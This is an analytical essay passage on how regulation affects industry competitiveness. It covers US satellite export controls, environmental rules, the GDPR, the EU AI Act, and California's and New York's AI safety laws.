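The survey also shows that a rule can cause losses far larger than the cost of complying with it. Complying with export controls cost the American space industry about $49 million a year, roughly a tenth of one percent of its sales. The government denied fewer than one percent of ITAR license applications, yet companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, about twelve times what they spent on compliance, mainly because approvals took so long. The companies wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to overstate their losses, but they could also have left out sales lost to customers who never asked for a bid.

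Even the Departments of Defense and State, which helped run the controls, came to agree with the industry. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that the rules put American manufacturers at a "distinct competitive disadvantage" and brought little security benefit, because other countries sold equivalent satellites under looser controls. It recommended moving ordinary communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list, with safeguards because the satellites could still help a less advanced country's military. Congress allowed the move, which took effect in 2014.

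#### How much of the fall the rules caused

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, makes the main case against blaming the rules. He points out that the American share of revenue was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) repeated the old figures, which stopped before the recovery. The strict rules had also covered satellites for most of the years since 1976, including years when American companies dominated the market.

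Timing also weakens the industry's account. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, typically two or three years after the order. Many of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were therefore ordered before the rules changed, and about half of the fall in revenue share had happened by 2001.

Hoffner thinks the collapse of the telecommunications boom was a key cause. World satellite revenue averaged about $10 billion a year both before the change and in 2002–2006, so a smaller market can't be the whole explanation. But the collapse may have hit American companies harder, because they had built most of the large groups of low-orbit satellites launched in the late 1990s, and few such orders followed. For geosynchronous satellites alone, the American share fell by 10 points instead of 19. Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues (2012), in *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit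 and Non-Profit Space Communities*, give a much larger fall for these satellites, from over 70 percent in 1995 to under 30 percent ten years later. They may have compared single years, in which a few contracts can change the share greatly.

European manufacturers also benefited from a strong dollar and from some European buyers' preference for European suppliers. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) also mentions general overcapacity among manufacturers.

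Hoffner's evidence doesn't show that the rules were harmless. The revenue figures include government satellites, so American military spending could have lifted the share in 2013 while commercial exporters were still struggling. He accepts that the share might have been higher without the rules. He also found that Thales's best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite contained unlicensed American parts, but customers had bought it believing the label.

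Average annual American satellite revenue was about $2.4 billion lower in 2002–2006 than in 1996–1998. The industry's own estimates differ on how much of this fall the rules caused. The lost sales in the survey come to $588 million a year, about a quarter of the fall. The Aerospace Industries Association's estimate, reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*, was $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, which would be most of it. Given the timing and the lost low-orbit orders, a share nearer a quarter seems more likely, though the data are too rough for confidence.

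William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, said in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the American market share was "permanently lost". Two years later it was higher than before the rule change. The Satellite Industry Association (2026) puts the American share of manufacturing revenue in 2025 at 47 percent, lower than in 2013 despite the looser rules. The industry's methods may have changed between those years, but the swing is a reason not to credit or blame any one rule for market share.

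Most of the business that American companies lost went to European allies, not to China. But the rules pushed China to rely less on American technology, and China sold its own satellites to Nigeria and Venezuela. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that export controls can speed up innovation in the country they target.

### Environmental and privacy rules

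Economists have studied environmental regulation for much longer than AI regulation. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. Strict rules somewhat reduced trade, jobs and productivity, especially in energy-intensive industries. But wages, transport costs and distance from customers usually had more influence on where companies produced.

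The review gives less support to Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde's 1995 argument that good environmental rules can prompt enough innovation to cover their cost. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that rules led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains didn't appear large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated companies. A steel plant is also expensive to move, while an AI developer can move its staff more easily, although it has less reason to if a law covers everyone selling in a market.

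Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, have found larger losses. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but the researchers argue that the missing new apps matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. They estimate that the law reduced the benefit people got from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting gains in privacy.

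Investors seem to have reacted as well. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared young technology companies in Europe and the United States and estimated that the law had reduced the number of European venture deals by 17.6 percent. They had only a few months of data from after the law took effect, so some investors may just have been waiting. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, found a slower effect on data storage, with European companies storing 26 percent less data than comparable American ones two years after the law took effect.

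These harms are real, but most of them are not evidence that Europe lost ground to a rival. The GDPR also applies to American and Chinese apps with European users, so a developer serving those users couldn't escape it by moving out of Europe. A study of website suppliers by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found something closer to what opponents of regulation predict. After the law took effect, websites used fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and they were less likely to drop Google than its smaller competitors. The law therefore strengthened an American company's position in Europe, at least for a while.

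### The European AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several European cities.

The French developer Mistral, founded in spring 2023, wanted the EU's AI Act to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect European developers. The compromise in December kept some rules but reserved the strictest for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and gave open models exemptions. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed lawmakers who had heard it argue for European independence.

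Mistral survived, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and was worth €11.7 billion by September 2025. The warning concerned a stricter draft, so this doesn't prove it wrong. Mistral has kept asking for relief. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in calling for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In 2026 Parliament and the member governments backed a delay.

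No European developer was among the leaders at the end of 2026, but the EU's AI Act can't have put Europe behind, because Europe was already behind when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Investors may have held back in anticipation of the Act, but Europe had also fallen behind in search engines, social networks and smartphones, mostly before the GDPR existed.

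Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, attributes this record to other causes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). European companies face many national markets, have less access to venture capital, and operate under harsher bankruptcy laws, and Europe attracts fewer skilled immigrants than the United States. Her explanation fits the timing well but doesn't rule out harm from regulation, and the GDPR studies suggest that the law made Europe's weak position somewhat worse. A year or two of data on the AI Act isn't enough to separate these causes, especially when the EU keeps postponing parts of it.

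### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million the year before (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

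In the debate over California's SB 53, an AI safety disclosure law, some companies and investors warned that differing state rules would complicate compliance, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, while Anthropic called the law workable. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said it risked squeezing out startups, although the revenue threshold exempts them from most of its requirements. Lawmakers had also softened the bill. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions of who is covered, but the final version leaves this to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

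The super PAC network Leading the Future said that New York's RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no results yet to compare with the prediction.

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, American developers still had the best models and were releasing new ones quickly. This is evidence against an immediate disaster but not against a small delay. Scott Alexander estimated that such laws would shorten the American lead by three to six days. Existing comparisons of American and Chinese models can't show whether that is right or five times too low, because their estimates of the gap differ by months. The law also requires little that the largest developers weren't already doing, since most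 had published safety policies before it passed. Even several more years of data on SB 53 would be of little use in predicting the effect of a rule that made developers wait 90 days before each release.
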